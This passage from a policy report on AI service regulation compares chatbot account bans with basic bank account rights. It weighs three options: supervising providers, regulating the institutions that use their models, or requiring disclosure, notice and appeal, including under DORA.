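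The right to a basic bank account is the closest precedent for regulating account bans. EU law gives consumers who live legally in the EU a right to such an account, but not to an overdraft. A bank can close the account only for reasons listed in the law, such as deliberate criminal use, false information or two years without a transaction. It must normally give two months' written notice and explain why, but it can act immediately in cases of crime or false information. In Britain, banks must normally give 90 days' notice before closing an account if the contract was made since late April 2026.

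Chatbot users could benefit from a published list of reasons for suspension, an explanation when they are suspended, notice in cases that aren't urgent, and a way to complain. A provider could also offer a limited account, with text replies but no agents or file uploads, to someone whose violation was minor. But a general right to an account with a particular provider is hard to justify, because few people need any one chatbot the way they need a bank account to receive wages and pay rent. Banks also know who their customers are, whereas one person can open many free chatbot accounts, and a rule requiring two months' notice would apply to every one of them.

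### Three options

Governments could supervise the providers, regulate the institutions that use their models, or require only disclosure, notice and a fair appeal.

| | Supervise providers | Regulate institutions | Disclosure, notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Tests, inspections and incident reports | Fallbacks, exit plans and practice without AI | Causes of outages, notice of retirements, reasons for bans and human review |
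| Who benefits most | Sectors in which many firms share a supplier | Patients and bank customers | Individuals and small businesses |
| Main weakness | Does little for a person with a wrongly banned account | An institution can't see how many others share its supplier | Doesn't keep any service running |
| Risk to safety | Low, unless the law also punishes downtime | Low; makes shutdowns easier | Low, if urgent bans and shutdowns are exempt |

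Disclosure, notice and appeal duties are the easiest to justify for every large provider. If Anthropic spent four hours explaining each of its roughly 33 incidents a month, that would take 132 hours, less than one full-time job. Human review of appeals would cost more, but a company of Anthropic's size could afford the estimated 150 or so staff discussed earlier. Smaller providers could have longer deadlines and simpler reports. These duties would help people choose a provider, plan for a model's retirement and recover a lost account, though they would not have prevented any of the outages described here.

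Regulating institutions makes sense where a failure can injure someone or stop an essential service. Banks are already regulated this way, and European regulators are still adding detail. *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026) reports on new guidelines for managing the risk that an important IT provider has an outage or can't continue a critical service. Hospitals could have similar duties for software that sorts urgent messages or supports treatment. A clinic with six doctors can't inspect an AI provider or negotiate with it, so its software vendor should take most of the responsibility by naming the model it uses, announcing changes and labelling drafts written by a substitute model.

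Regulators are justified in directly supervising the providers of the few services that many institutions depend on at the same time. The officials in Paris are therefore probably right that DORA will need to cover specialist AI developers. This is a reason to supervise the models that banks use for payments or security, but not to treat ChatGPT as a utility for everyone. Supervision could also extend beyond the designated companies. UK Finance notes that the Bank of England expects resilience from other important suppliers too.

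Regulators need better information to decide which services qualify as critical. Supervisors can combine the supplier registers that banks keep under DORA to see how many important functions rely on the same company. But a bank may buy AI through a cloud company or another software vendor, and Business Quarter points out that the bank must still consider its dependence on the model's developer. If every register named the model behind each important service and its backup, supervisors could see when several banks plan to switch to the same provider.
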